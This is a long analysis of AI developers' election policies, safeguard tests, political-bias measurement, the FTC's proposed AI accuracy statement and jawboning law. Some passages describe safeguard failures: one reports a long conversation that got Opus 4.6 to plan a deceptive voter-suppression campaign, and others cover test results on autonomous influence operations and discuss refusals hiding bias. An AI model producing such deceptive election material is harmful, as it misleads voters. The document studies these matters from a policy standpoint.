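Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reports that Anthropic next dropped its rule against "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data" in the November 2026 version. The change took effect nine days after the midterms. The persuasion experiments give some support for dropping the rule, because tailoring added little in most of them. But an opponent will still struggle to answer messages that differ from voter to voter.

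The same version strengthened the rules on fake sources. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms that had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The company had already banned this in several places, and it gathered those rules into one section that covers both commercial and political deception.

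### Google, Meta and xAI

Bernard compared the large developers' election plans in June 2026 and found much less from the others. Google's election statement covered deceptive advertising, manipulated media and misinformation on YouTube, but not rules against using Gemini or Google's image and video generators to create deceptive content. Meta's statement did not mention safeguards for its chatbot or Llama models, though Llama's terms of use prohibit creating or promoting disinformation.

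Bernard found that xAI had no clear elections policy and cited a San Francisco Standard report that the company's chatbot would readily endorse candidates. Some smaller companies had more specific rules. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, prohibited use for political campaigns, and ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, had an election policy and some safeguards.

The companies with the strictest published rules aren't necessarily the ones whose tools matter most for deepfakes. Even if Anthropic's rules were perfect, the committee would still need to get its footage elsewhere.

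### How the companies enforce their rules

A written rule has no effect unless the company builds it into the product. Anthropic first trains its model by rewarding responses that show certain values and traits, including equal treatment of different political views. On Claude.ai, its consumer service, it then adds a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model receives at the start of every conversation, with explicit directions on political neutrality. A vendor that builds its own product on Claude normally writes its own system prompt, so its chatbot may lack these directions.

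Separate programs called classifiers scan for signs of prohibited use. Futurism's *This is what it took?* reports that OpenAI was working on one for political content in 2023 and had intervened over how another firm was advertising its technology for political use. Classifiers detect patterns in text, so they should be better at spotting a request for 10,000 fundraising emails than a false claim about a voting record.

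Investigators deal with the most organised abuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations, including influence operations, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI has published similar reports since February 2024. Investigators can connect accounts that look harmless individually, but only after the operation has started.

The remaining layers apply to images. In October 2026 OpenAI began to answer requests for pictures of election interference, or pictures that might discourage voting, with cartoon-style illustrations. A user can still get a picture of a ballot box in a river, but nobody is likely to mistake it for a photograph. This is a neat compromise because it allows satire and doesn't require OpenAI to guess the user's motives.

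OpenAI also adds C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark to the images its tools generate. C2PA is an industry standard for signed metadata, which can record where an image came from. SynthID, which Google developed, is an invisible watermark in the image itself. The watermark carries less information but can survive a screenshot, which metadata usually doesn't. OpenAI offers a public tool that checks for both, and platforms can use the same signals to decide what to label.

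A mark of this kind can show that a particular company's tool made an image. Its absence shows very little, because the image may have come from a tool that adds no mark, and Bernard notes that a determined person can strip marks out. The marks also don't show whether an image is deceptive, a weakness they share with "made with AI" labels.

### What the safeguard tests found

In *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026), Anthropic reported several tests it had designed and run on its own models.

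The first test used 600 prompts in pairs. Half were harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign content. The model had to refuse the harmful requests and help with the legitimate ones, so a model that refused everything would have scored only 50 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 percent of the time.

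The second test simulated influence operations, in which someone tries over several messages to use the model to manipulate opinion with fake personas or fabricated content. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90 percent of the time. Compared with the first test's results, these are much weaker than they look, because a real operator can keep trying until an attempt succeeds.

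Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run an influence campaign from start to finish without human prompting. The latest models refused nearly every task when their training and safeguards were in place. Without the safeguards, Opus 4.7 and the more powerful Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks, though Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction.

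*Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a less favorable outside test from October, in which an older model, Opus 4.6, produced a plan for a deceptive campaign to discourage voting after a long conversation designed to get around its safeguards. One case doesn't show how often the safeguards fail, but it is consistent with the gap between Anthropic's first two tests.

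The April scores do not cover the newer Fable models. Anthropic's September report on misuse found influence operations that used older or smaller Claude models, but none that used Fable or Mythos-class models. Better safeguards might explain this, but so might price or the shorter time the newer models had been available.

Misuse appears to be rare among ordinary users. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002 percent of 250,000 conversations from one week, or about five, broke the company's election rules. The figure depends on the company's own software recognising violations. It is also a poor guide to organised deception, since one of those five conversations could have been used to write messages for a hundred thousand voters.

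In Anthropic's test of voter information, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 92 and 95 percent of more than 600 questions about the midterms. But searching evidently doesn't ensure a correct answer. In October, Gardner's researchers examined answers about how to vote and found that a third of Claude's were outdated or wrong.

The outside tests of OpenAI's campaign ban predate the 2024 election. The Washington Post found in 2023 that ChatGPT would readily break the rules, and the Mozilla Foundation took about five minutes with an ordinary paid account to produce campaign ads tailored to different kinds of voter. These tests show that the ban was largely unenforced at the time, but they are weak evidence about ChatGPT in 2026 because OpenAI has since replaced both the models and the monitoring.

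### Measuring political bias

A company that decides what campaigns may write should at least treat the parties alike. Anthropic tests this before each model launch by prompting the model with views from across the political spectrum and comparing its responses. A model that wrote a long defence of one position and a single sentence for the other would score badly. Opus 4.7 scored 95 percent and Sonnet 4.6 96 percent. *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating* (Roytburg, 2025) reported a similar score in November 2025, when the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI".

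In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced its own evaluation of whether ChatGPT stays objective on political topics. Bernard reports that the company found GPT-5 less biased than earlier models but saw room for improvement.

Both companies count it against a model if it declines to discuss certain political topics. A model that refuses to discuss abortion with anyone treats both sides alike, and Bernard finds it hard to see why such refusals are a sign of political bias, unless one accepts the view, now common on the American right, that refusal is a form of censorship.

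A better reason to count refusals is that they can easily hide bias. A model might write a fluent essay for a higher minimum wage and decline to write one against it. Evaluators who ignored refusals would miss this bias. If they rewarded refusals, a model could score best by never discussing politics, which would make it useless to a voter trying to understand a ballot measure.

Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that people mostly asked Claude for information, but were much more likely to want help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures. Voters may have little other information about these contests, so a slight slant in Claude's answers could matter more there than in a Senate race.

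An overall score of 95 percent doesn't show whether the failures fall mainly on one party. A direct test would be to give a model matched requests that differ only in the party's name, some honest and some deceptive, and count the refusals on each side. Anthropic has published its method and prompts, so outsiders can check part of this. It has also asked three outside organisations to join a broader review of how its models handle free expression.

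Even a fair model might refuse one party more often if the pattern of false claims that Lin, Czarnek and colleagues found also holds for campaigns' requests. A Republican consultant who tallied refusals would see bias, while Anthropic would conclude that its rule was working. They could settle the disagreement only by examining the requests, which campaigns have good reason to keep private.

Equal treatment is a suitable standard for a question such as whether to raise the minimum wage, but a balanced answer would be wrong if the question were whether a candidate cast a particular vote.

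### What the rules cannot reach

Open-weight models are the largest gap in this system. The developer publishes the model's files, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. The developer then has no account to suspend and no conversation to scan. The user can also replace the standing instructions and retrain the model to refuse less. In practice, Llama's prohibition on disinformation depends on users choosing to comply.

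A campaign that doesn't want to run its own model can also switch to a company with looser rules. Strict policies may therefore displace more deceptive work than they prevent. They still add some cost and delay, and probably stop careless users, but a professional firm will know which tools block such requests. Strict companies also lose business by refusing, which gives them a reason to relax their rules. Anthropic said it narrowed its own ban in 2025 because users had complained.

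### Whether a few companies should decide

Critics can agree with everything in these policies and still object that AI companies wrote them. If most campaigns come to depend on three or four AI models, the unelected companies behind those models will decide which kinds of campaigning are practical. OpenAI's rule in particular forbids speech that is true, lawful and ordinary, a restriction few people would tolerate in a word processor.

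The companies can reply that nobody has to supply a tool for a purpose they dislike. A printer may refuse to print a leaflet, and a speechwriter may refuse to work for a candidate. The reasoning in *Moody* probably protects a developer's decision about what its model will write, although lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot's output is anyone's speech. A model is more like a speechwriter than a word processor because it composes the text.

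A refusal from an AI model also harms a campaign less than a refusal from a platform. A candidate whom ChatGPT turns away can still write the email herself and send it, but she loses access to an audience if Meta turns her away. The gaps in the safeguards help the companies' case too, because no company has a censor's power as long as campaigns can get open-weight models and tools from less restrictive rivals. If every developer adopted OpenAI's rule and open-weight models disappeared, the censorship objection would be much stronger, but the protection against deception would be too.

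The companies are also under more government pressure than this argument assumes. Bernard describes a March 2026 letter in which Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, recommended measures to technology companies against deceptive election content. The administration's complaints about "woke AI" and the FTC's July 2026 proposal on slanted answers put pressure on companies from the other direction. A company that changes its rules to satisfy either side is legally making a private choice, but it may not be choosing freely.

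### How even-handed the policies are

OpenAI and Anthropic employees, along with the software they build, decide which requests break the rules. None of these employees owes their job to a candidate, which is an improvement on Washington's old commission. But the companies have political interests too. OpenAI, for example, supports the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which, as Bernard notes, seems to put no burden on the companies whose models make the deepfakes. OpenAI's employees have less room to act on these interests when enforcing the campaign ban, because counting messages takes less judgment than deciding whether a leaflet is misleading.

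Neither policy names a party. Both avoid the one-sidedness that Judge Mendez found in California's law: OpenAI forbids mass-produced messages for a candidate as well as against one, and Anthropic's ban on false information covers false claims that flatter a candidate. The policies' effects could still be uneven. A ban on mass-produced messages most restricts whichever party relies more on AI to write them, and it favours candidates who can afford a staff.

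It is unknown whether the companies apply the rules evenly. Neither Anthropic's April update nor OpenAI's election statement breaks down refusals or suspensions by party. OpenAI may also exempt particular partners from its restrictions case by case, and Anthropic may adapt its rules for certain government customers. There is no sign that either has done this for a campaign, but an exception for one party's consultants would make the rules favor that party despite their neutral wording.

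Users have weak rights of appeal. OpenAI's policy lets anyone who thinks the company has made a mistake appeal, but sets no deadline for an answer. Anthropic's Usage Policy doesn't mention appeals, but gives an address for reporting biased outputs. The November version also lets the company act when it suspects a violation, whereas the previous version required it to have learned of a violation. It adds milder responses, such as a warning, which may make mistakes less damaging. A campaign that loses its account the weekend before an election will still have to finish its work with another tool, whatever the company decides the following week.

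## When consumer protection law is turned on political content

Officials and politicians have sometimes tried to use deception law against political content anyway. Since 2023, their targets have been a pollster, a media watchdog and the companies behind four chatbots. The most ambitious attempt is a policy statement the FTC proposed in July 2026. Under the FTC's theory, an AI company violates Section 5 if it secretly steers its model's answers towards an ideological goal.

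The proposal concerns people like Taylor, who asked Claude how to vote in Los Angeles and could not know what had shaped the answer. It would not affect the candidate video, because the committee isn't selling an AI system.

### How the FTC's argument works

The fullest outside account of the argument is Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), by a law firm. The argument has six steps:

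1. AI companies tell the public that their systems aim to give the best answer that technology and resources allow.
2. Users believe this and rely on the answers.
3. A company therefore misleads users if it steers answers towards a goal they neither requested nor would expect.
4. The deception is material, because people choose and pay for a system on the strength of those promises.
5. The company can avoid liability by disclosing the goal clearly.
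6. A state law that requires undisclosed steering is no excuse, and Section 5 overrides it if the two conflict.

The FTC bases the first step partly on slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner". For the second, it cites a figure that more than 90 percent of the time, users accept AI answers without checking them. Its main example of steering is a hypothetical company that trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions to correct what the company sees as "historical injustices".

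The theory doesn't cover ordinary hallucinations, meaning mistakes that come from the limits of the technology, but a company could still be liable for misstating how often they happen. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the FTC accepts that AI systems balance several goals, such as brevity and accuracy, and that users may ask for fiction.

The FTC's proposal is aimed mainly at deliberate slant. Claude's recommendation to Taylor would be an example if Anthropic had secretly trained Claude to favour Karen Bass. The FTC would probably regard a vote by Nithya Raman that Claude had invented as a hallucination. The proposal therefore leaves out most of the wrong deadlines and nonexistent races that testers found in 2026, although there is much more evidence of these errors than of deliberate slant.

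A disclosure would have to be prominent and lasting, so neither a sentence in the terms of service nor a single notice that later advertising contradicts would be enough. The proposal leaves open a question raised by Arnold & Porter, whether a company could simply say that its system complies with anti-discrimination law.

The sixth step has the least to do with politics. The FTC's main example is Colorado's AI law, which concerns discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. The FTC fears that developers will alter their models' output to avoid liability under that law. Sayyed sees no real conflict, since a company could obey the law and tell its users so, and the FTC itself says that disclosure removes the deception. Arnold & Porter think the FTC might answer that the state law is still an obstacle to the purpose of the federal one. Even if a court accepted that argument, the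 state deepfake laws would probably be safe, because they mostly regulate what people publish and don't require AI companies to alter truthful answers.

### The two executive orders behind it

The proposal grew out of two orders by President Trump. Executive Order 14319, from July 2025, bars federal agencies from buying AI models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF quote the order's list of objectionable ideas, which includes critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism. They accept that the government may be entitled to apply that list to its own purchases.

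Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, went beyond purchasing by directing the FTC to explain when the ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. According to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, the order also created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and called for an FCC proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models.

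In March 2026 the think tank TechFreedom (2026) urged the FTC to take public comments before issuing a new statement, and the FTC took them. TechFreedom also pointed out that the 1983 statement on deception distilled decades of decided cases, while the new one would have no comparable case law to summarise, because none of the FTC's consumer cases about AI appeared to have produced a ruling on the merits.

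The FTC voted 2–0 to publish the proposal (FTC, 2026). The agency is supposed to have five commissioners, with no more than three from one party, but Trump had fired both Democrats in March 2025, and the two who voted were Republicans. Comments closed on 31 July. At the end of August the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal, and it is unclear whether the Commission has adopted it since. Adoption would have limited effect, because a policy statement doesn't bind companies or courts, and the FTC could test the same theory in a lawsuit without one.

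### The case for treating slant as a defect

A hidden slant in a chatbot is a defect the buyer cannot see. Taylor could not easily spot a slant in the chatbot's answer to her, and nobody else saw that answer, whereas a newspaper's critics all read the same page.

People also seem to check AI answers very little. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), FDD, a foreign policy think tank, cites Pew Research Center findings that people who see an AI summary in their search results click on its sources only 1 percent of the time. Pew also found that about half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024. FDD argues that a company may therefore mislead users by leaving out what shaped an answer.

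FDD is worried about foreign propaganda. State-controlled media publish a lot of free content, so AI models readily learn from it and cite it. FDD wants the FTC to make companies disclose when an answer relies heavily on such sources. This argument has nothing to do with "woke AI", which suggests the principle could appeal to people who dislike the FTC's examples.

According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC is concerned that people may pay for a service that doesn't behave as advertised, or rely on worse answers because of the developer's "hidden agenda". America First Legal, a conservative group founded by the Trump adviser Stephen Miller, urged the FTC to adopt the statement in full. The group argues, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*, that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models treat liberal values as neutral,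 and that a reasonable buyer wouldn't expect this from the advertising.

Supporters of the proposal could make their best argument with a case of secret payment. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) opposes the proposal but accepts that a chatbot can deceive users by recommending products because of a hidden financial interest. The FTC can act if a hotel chain secretly pays for recommendations, and Taylor would have at least as much reason to feel cheated if a campaign secretly paid for Claude to recommend its candidate. A lawyer could reply that advice about hotels is commercial speech and advice about candidates is not. But the company would still have sold Taylor an adviser without telling her that a campaign was paying for its advice.

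The remedy is also fairly mild in theory. A company could make its chatbot as progressive or conservative as it liked if it told users about the slant.

The FTC lacks evidence that companies are doing this. Sayyed thinks the concern is genuine, but he points out that the proposal relies mainly on one news report about an Anthropic employee's remarks. The FTC requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for their claims, and he thinks it should hold itself to a similar standard. It could use its power to order companies to report what they promise and whether they steer their models. The 90 percent figure doesn't supply the missing evidence either. It suggests that people trust the answers, but it doesn't show what they believe about how companies train the models.

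### Claims about a chatbot and answers from it

The FTC has clear authority to act when a company makes a false claim about its own product. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The FTC alleged that testing showed the tool was 53 percent accurate on general text.

A company's claim about its own product can have a political subject. Anthropic, for example, publishes scores for how evenly its models treat opposing political views. If Anthropic had invented the scores, the FTC could prove the deception from the company's test records without taking a position on abortion or taxes. The FTC could also prove deception without taking a political position if a company promised that its chatbot had no instructions about candidates, but the system prompt included an instruction to praise one.

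If a chatbot tells a voter that the Affordable Care Act paid for abortions, the FTC cannot call the answer slanted without taking a side in the political dispute that Steven Driehaus brought before the Ohio Elections Commission.

Words such as "accurate" and "objective" are harder to classify because they describe the product by describing its answers. Szóka and colleagues write that the FTC "cannot police claims of accuracy or objectivity without policing accuracy and objectivity". They compare such claims to the *Encyclopedia Americana*'s 1922 promise to readers that it was free of political and religious bias "of any kind". The FTC later brought cases against encyclopedia publishers over their sales practices, but it never audited an encyclopedia for bias.

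The FTC has also turned down requests from both political sides to act on political content. In 2004 the progressive group MoveOn.org asked it to investigate Fox News's slogan, "Fair and Balanced". The Republican chairman, Timothy Muris, refused, saying there was "no way to evaluate this petition without evaluating the content of the news". In 2020 Republican lawmakers wanted the FTC to act against alleged censorship by online platforms. Joe Simons, then the chairman and also a Republican, answered that the agency's authority covered commercial speech and not "political content curation".

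The FTC has gone further when a book's advertising promised better health. In 1967 it ruled against Rodale Press, which had advertised a health encyclopedia as containing the answer to any health problem. In a 2021 case about a book on diabetes, a federal court declined to judge the author's medical theories but found that the FTC could act on two misrepresentations in the advertising.

Szóka and colleagues conclude that the FTC has acted on claims about the content of media only when the claims were objectively disprovable and involved health. That may describe its past cases, but the deception test doesn't require a claim to involve health, so it could also cover a promise of accuracy about checkable facts, such as a registration deadline.

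Grok is probably the closest real example of what the FTC describes. xAI advertises it as "truth-seeking". CyberScoop reports that Elon Musk has publicly admitted to intervening when Grok's answers upset him, and that on some topics, including race relations in South Africa, it now reflects his views. Company records could show whether Musk ordered a change, so the FTC would not need to take a position on race relations in South Africa. The agency would still have to show that reasonable users took "truth-seeking" to mean that the owner would not interfere. The proposal mentions Grok only in a footnote that quotes its advertising.

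### Who would decide what counts as accurate

The proposal drew more than 300 comments, most of them critical. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF object that there is no neutral version of an AI model for a company to depart from. Until developers have trained it to favor some answers over others, a model is useless for most tasks and may not even stop generating text when an answer is complete. A particular fact in an answer can be accurate, but the groups argue that calling a whole model accurate makes no more sense than calling a search engine's ranking accurate.

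The groups are right that developers have no neutral version of a model to build, and this rules out a general duty of neutrality, but it doesn't excuse a company that lies about a specific instruction. A newspaper has no neutral version either, yet anyone can tell ordinary editing from a secret order to favour one candidate.

The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, instead distinguishes speech from conduct. It treats the rules that OpenAI writes for ChatGPT's answers as editorial choices, much like the content rules that the Supreme Court discussed in *Moody*. But it treats an employer's use of AI to reject job applicants as conduct, so states may forbid the employer to discriminate. The ACLU adds that laws against bias can make a system more accurate. An algorithm at LinkedIn had recommended men for jobs more often because they applied more aggressively, not because they were better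 qualified. If the ACLU is correct, the FTC proposes to regulate constitutionally protected speech while discouraging states from regulating unprotected conduct.

The proposal is also one-sided as written. Sayyed notes that its examples of improper goals include "equity" and "left-wing ideology", while a footnote exempts limits that companies impose for cybersecurity. Yet an undisclosed safety refusal also steers users away from their goals. He would rewrite the principle to cover any undisclosed goal, whatever its politics, where evidence shows that consumers expected something else. That would be an improvement. Judge Mendez found viewpoint discrimination in a California law that mentioned only harm to candidates, and a judge like him would find it far more easily in a document that names one side's ideology.

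Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. That argument works for invented test scores, but it works poorly if the FTC first has to decide that an answer about slavery or policing gave too much weight to equity.

Critics on both left and right warn about what a later government could do with the same power. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF suggest that a future commission might find a "suppression of accuracy" in a model's answers about climate science or vaccine safety. The free-market R Street Institute shares the FTC's dislike of state AI laws, but its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the proposal as a potential "Pandora's Box" and rejects "algorithmic speech policing". In *Public Comment re*, the libertarian Cato Institute also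 welcomes the criticism of state laws but asks the FTC to show restraint with its own powers. This seems the most persuasive objection, partly because a president ordered this statement and the next one could easily order its opposite.

A disclosure requirement would only partly save the proposal. Under *Zauderer*, the government may require a seller to state uncontroversial facts. It might be able to make a company disclose that its chatbot's instructions tell it to avoid stereotypes, but it could not make the company say that the chatbot puts ideology before accuracy, because the company disputes that claim.

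Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF say a requirement to publish system prompts might survive, because the prompts already exist and the company would not have to characterise them. Executive Order 14319 allows companies that sell AI to the government to comply by disclosing their system prompts. Published prompts would reveal an instruction to praise a candidate, but not a slant that the model picked up in training.

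### A pollster, a watchdog and a ranking of presidents

Three earlier attempts show how deception law has worked against political content in practice.

On 2 November 2024, three days before the presidential election, the *Des Moines Register* published a poll by Ann Selzer that put Kamala Harris three points ahead in Iowa. Donald Trump won the state by thirteen points. In December he sued Selzer, the newspaper and its owner, saying the poll was election interference. He sued under Iowa's consumer fraud law, which covers deception in connection with the advertisement or sale of consumer merchandise.

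Under this theory, a court would have to treat a mistaken poll as a defective product and the electorate as its customers. If selling copies were enough to bring a newspaper under consumer protection law, a reader could sue over any story that turned out to be wrong. A subscriber brought a similar case over the same poll, and a federal judge dismissed it in November 2025, treating the poll as protected speech.

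In June 2025, Trump moved to drop his federal case and filed a new one in state court, one day before an Iowa law took effect that helps defendants get weak lawsuits over speech dismissed. By the end of 2025, no court had held Selzer liable, but she had spent a year defending herself against lawsuits over a poll that was simply wrong.

Missouri's inquiry came closer to the FTC's theory. In July 2025 the state's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about their chatbots' responses to a request to rank the last five presidents "from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism". He complained that the chatbots had put Trump last, suggested this could be a deceptive business practice, and demanded internal documents about how the companies shaped such answers.

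That ranking can't be checked against a record, as a deadline can be checked against an election calendar, because people disagree about what counts as antisemitism in a president and how to weigh words against policies. Bailey also seems to have got a basic fact wrong, since the conservative website whose test he relied on had reported that Microsoft's Copilot declined to give a ranking. He left office that September, and the inquiry does not appear to have led to a lawsuit.

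The third target was Media Matters, a progressive group that monitors conservative media. In November 2023 it reported that X had shown major companies' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts, and several advertisers left. Ken Paxton, the Republican attorney general of Texas, opened an investigation under the state's deceptive trade practices law. Bailey opened another in Missouri, partly into whether the group had misled its donors.

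The donor question was at least a possible fraud claim, like the one Illinois brought against Telemarketing Associates. But a federal judge in Washington, D.C., concluded that both attorneys general had probably retaliated against Media Matters for its reporting and blocked their demands for documents. An appeals court upheld the order against Paxton in May 2025. Missouri dropped its investigation in a settlement.

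The FTC made its own demand that month, for documents about possible collusion in advertising boycotts. That is mainly a matter for competition law, which the FTC also enforces. In August 2025 another federal judge found that this demand, too, was probably retaliation and blocked it. The FTC appealed.

None of these efforts had produced a finding of deception by the end of 2025, but they still harmed their targets. Media Matters told the courts it had held back from some reporting because of the investigations. Ohio's complaint process had a similar flaw, since campaigns could do harm with a complaint they later abandoned. A demand for documents can do more harm than a complaint, because it comes from the state and may require months of legal work before anyone has alleged a violation.

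All three targets had displeased Republicans, but Democrats have used these powers too. In 2023 New Jersey's Democratic attorney general issued a subpoena under the state's consumer fraud law to a group of anti-abortion pregnancy centres, which took its challenge to the Supreme Court. The centres offer services to the public, so consumer law applied more plausibly to them than to a poll. They still had reason to wonder whether the state was investigating them because of their advertising or because they oppose abortion.

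### Pressure without a lawsuit

A government can also influence speech without going to court, by informally pressuring a private company to suppress or promote it. This is called jawboning. In an early example, a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for the young. The commission could not ban books, but it mentioned prosecution in its notices, and police officers followed up on them. The Supreme Court held in 1963 that this was unconstitutional censorship.

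The leading modern case is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers and banks in New York, urged them to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. The NRA alleged that she also privately told the insurer Lloyd's she would overlook unrelated violations of insurance law if it stopped doing business with gun groups.

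The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that, if this was true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but they may not coerce a company into punishing that group's speech for them. Courts distinguish persuasion from coercion by considering the official's tone and power over the recipient, whether the recipient felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

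*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month later, shows how hard it can be to bring such a case. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users argued that the Biden administration had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that none of them had standing to seek an order against the officials, because they had not shown that officials caused particular removals or were likely to cause more. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate such posts and had begun doing so before much of the contact took place. The Court did not decide whether the pressure was lawful.

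### Refusal policies adopted under pressure

Both rulings matter for the rules AI companies set on political requests. Senator Mark Warner's letter recommending measures against deceptive election content was probably lawful persuasion, because a single senator cannot fine OpenAI or open an FTC investigation. The FTC, however, can investigate and sue, and its proposal describes conduct it may treat as illegal.

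In its favour, the FTC made the proposal in public and invited criticism, which Vullo did not do with her alleged offer to Lloyd's. But Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that the proposal's vagueness and political origins create the conditions for jawboning. A company that is unsure what the FTC allows will probably avoid more than it has to. It will also have trouble challenging a nonbinding statement in court, so it may obey a legal theory that no judge has tested.

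A campaign that ChatGPT turned away would have the same problem as the plaintiffs in *Murthy*. It would have to prove that an official, and not OpenAI, was behind the refusal. OpenAI has restricted campaign work since March 2023, three years before Warner's letter. Anthropic said it loosened its rules in 2025 because users found them an obstacle. That explanation is plausible, but a company that had given in to the government would have good reason to offer the same one. A sudden change soon after a threat, or an internal message explaining the change, would be better evidence.

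Voters are in a worse position than campaigns. If a company made its chatbot's answers more favorable to the president to avoid an investigation, Taylor would get a different answer rather than a refusal, so she would have nothing to complain about. The FTC would have caused the steering towards an undisclosed political goal that it says it wants to prevent.

The company could sue most easily because it would receive the threats, but it might prefer not to if it wants federal contracts. Executive Order 14319 formally governs only what agencies buy, but it could affect everyone else. R Street observes that companies generally cannot build a separate version of a model for each state. For the same reason, a developer that adjusts its model to satisfy the government might give the adjusted version to all its users.

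Officials who go too far may not have to pay damages. When the NRA's case went back to the appeals court, the judges ruled in 2025 that Vullo was immune because the law had not been clear enough in 2018 for her to know she was breaking it. An official who did the same thing today would find that defence much harder to use.
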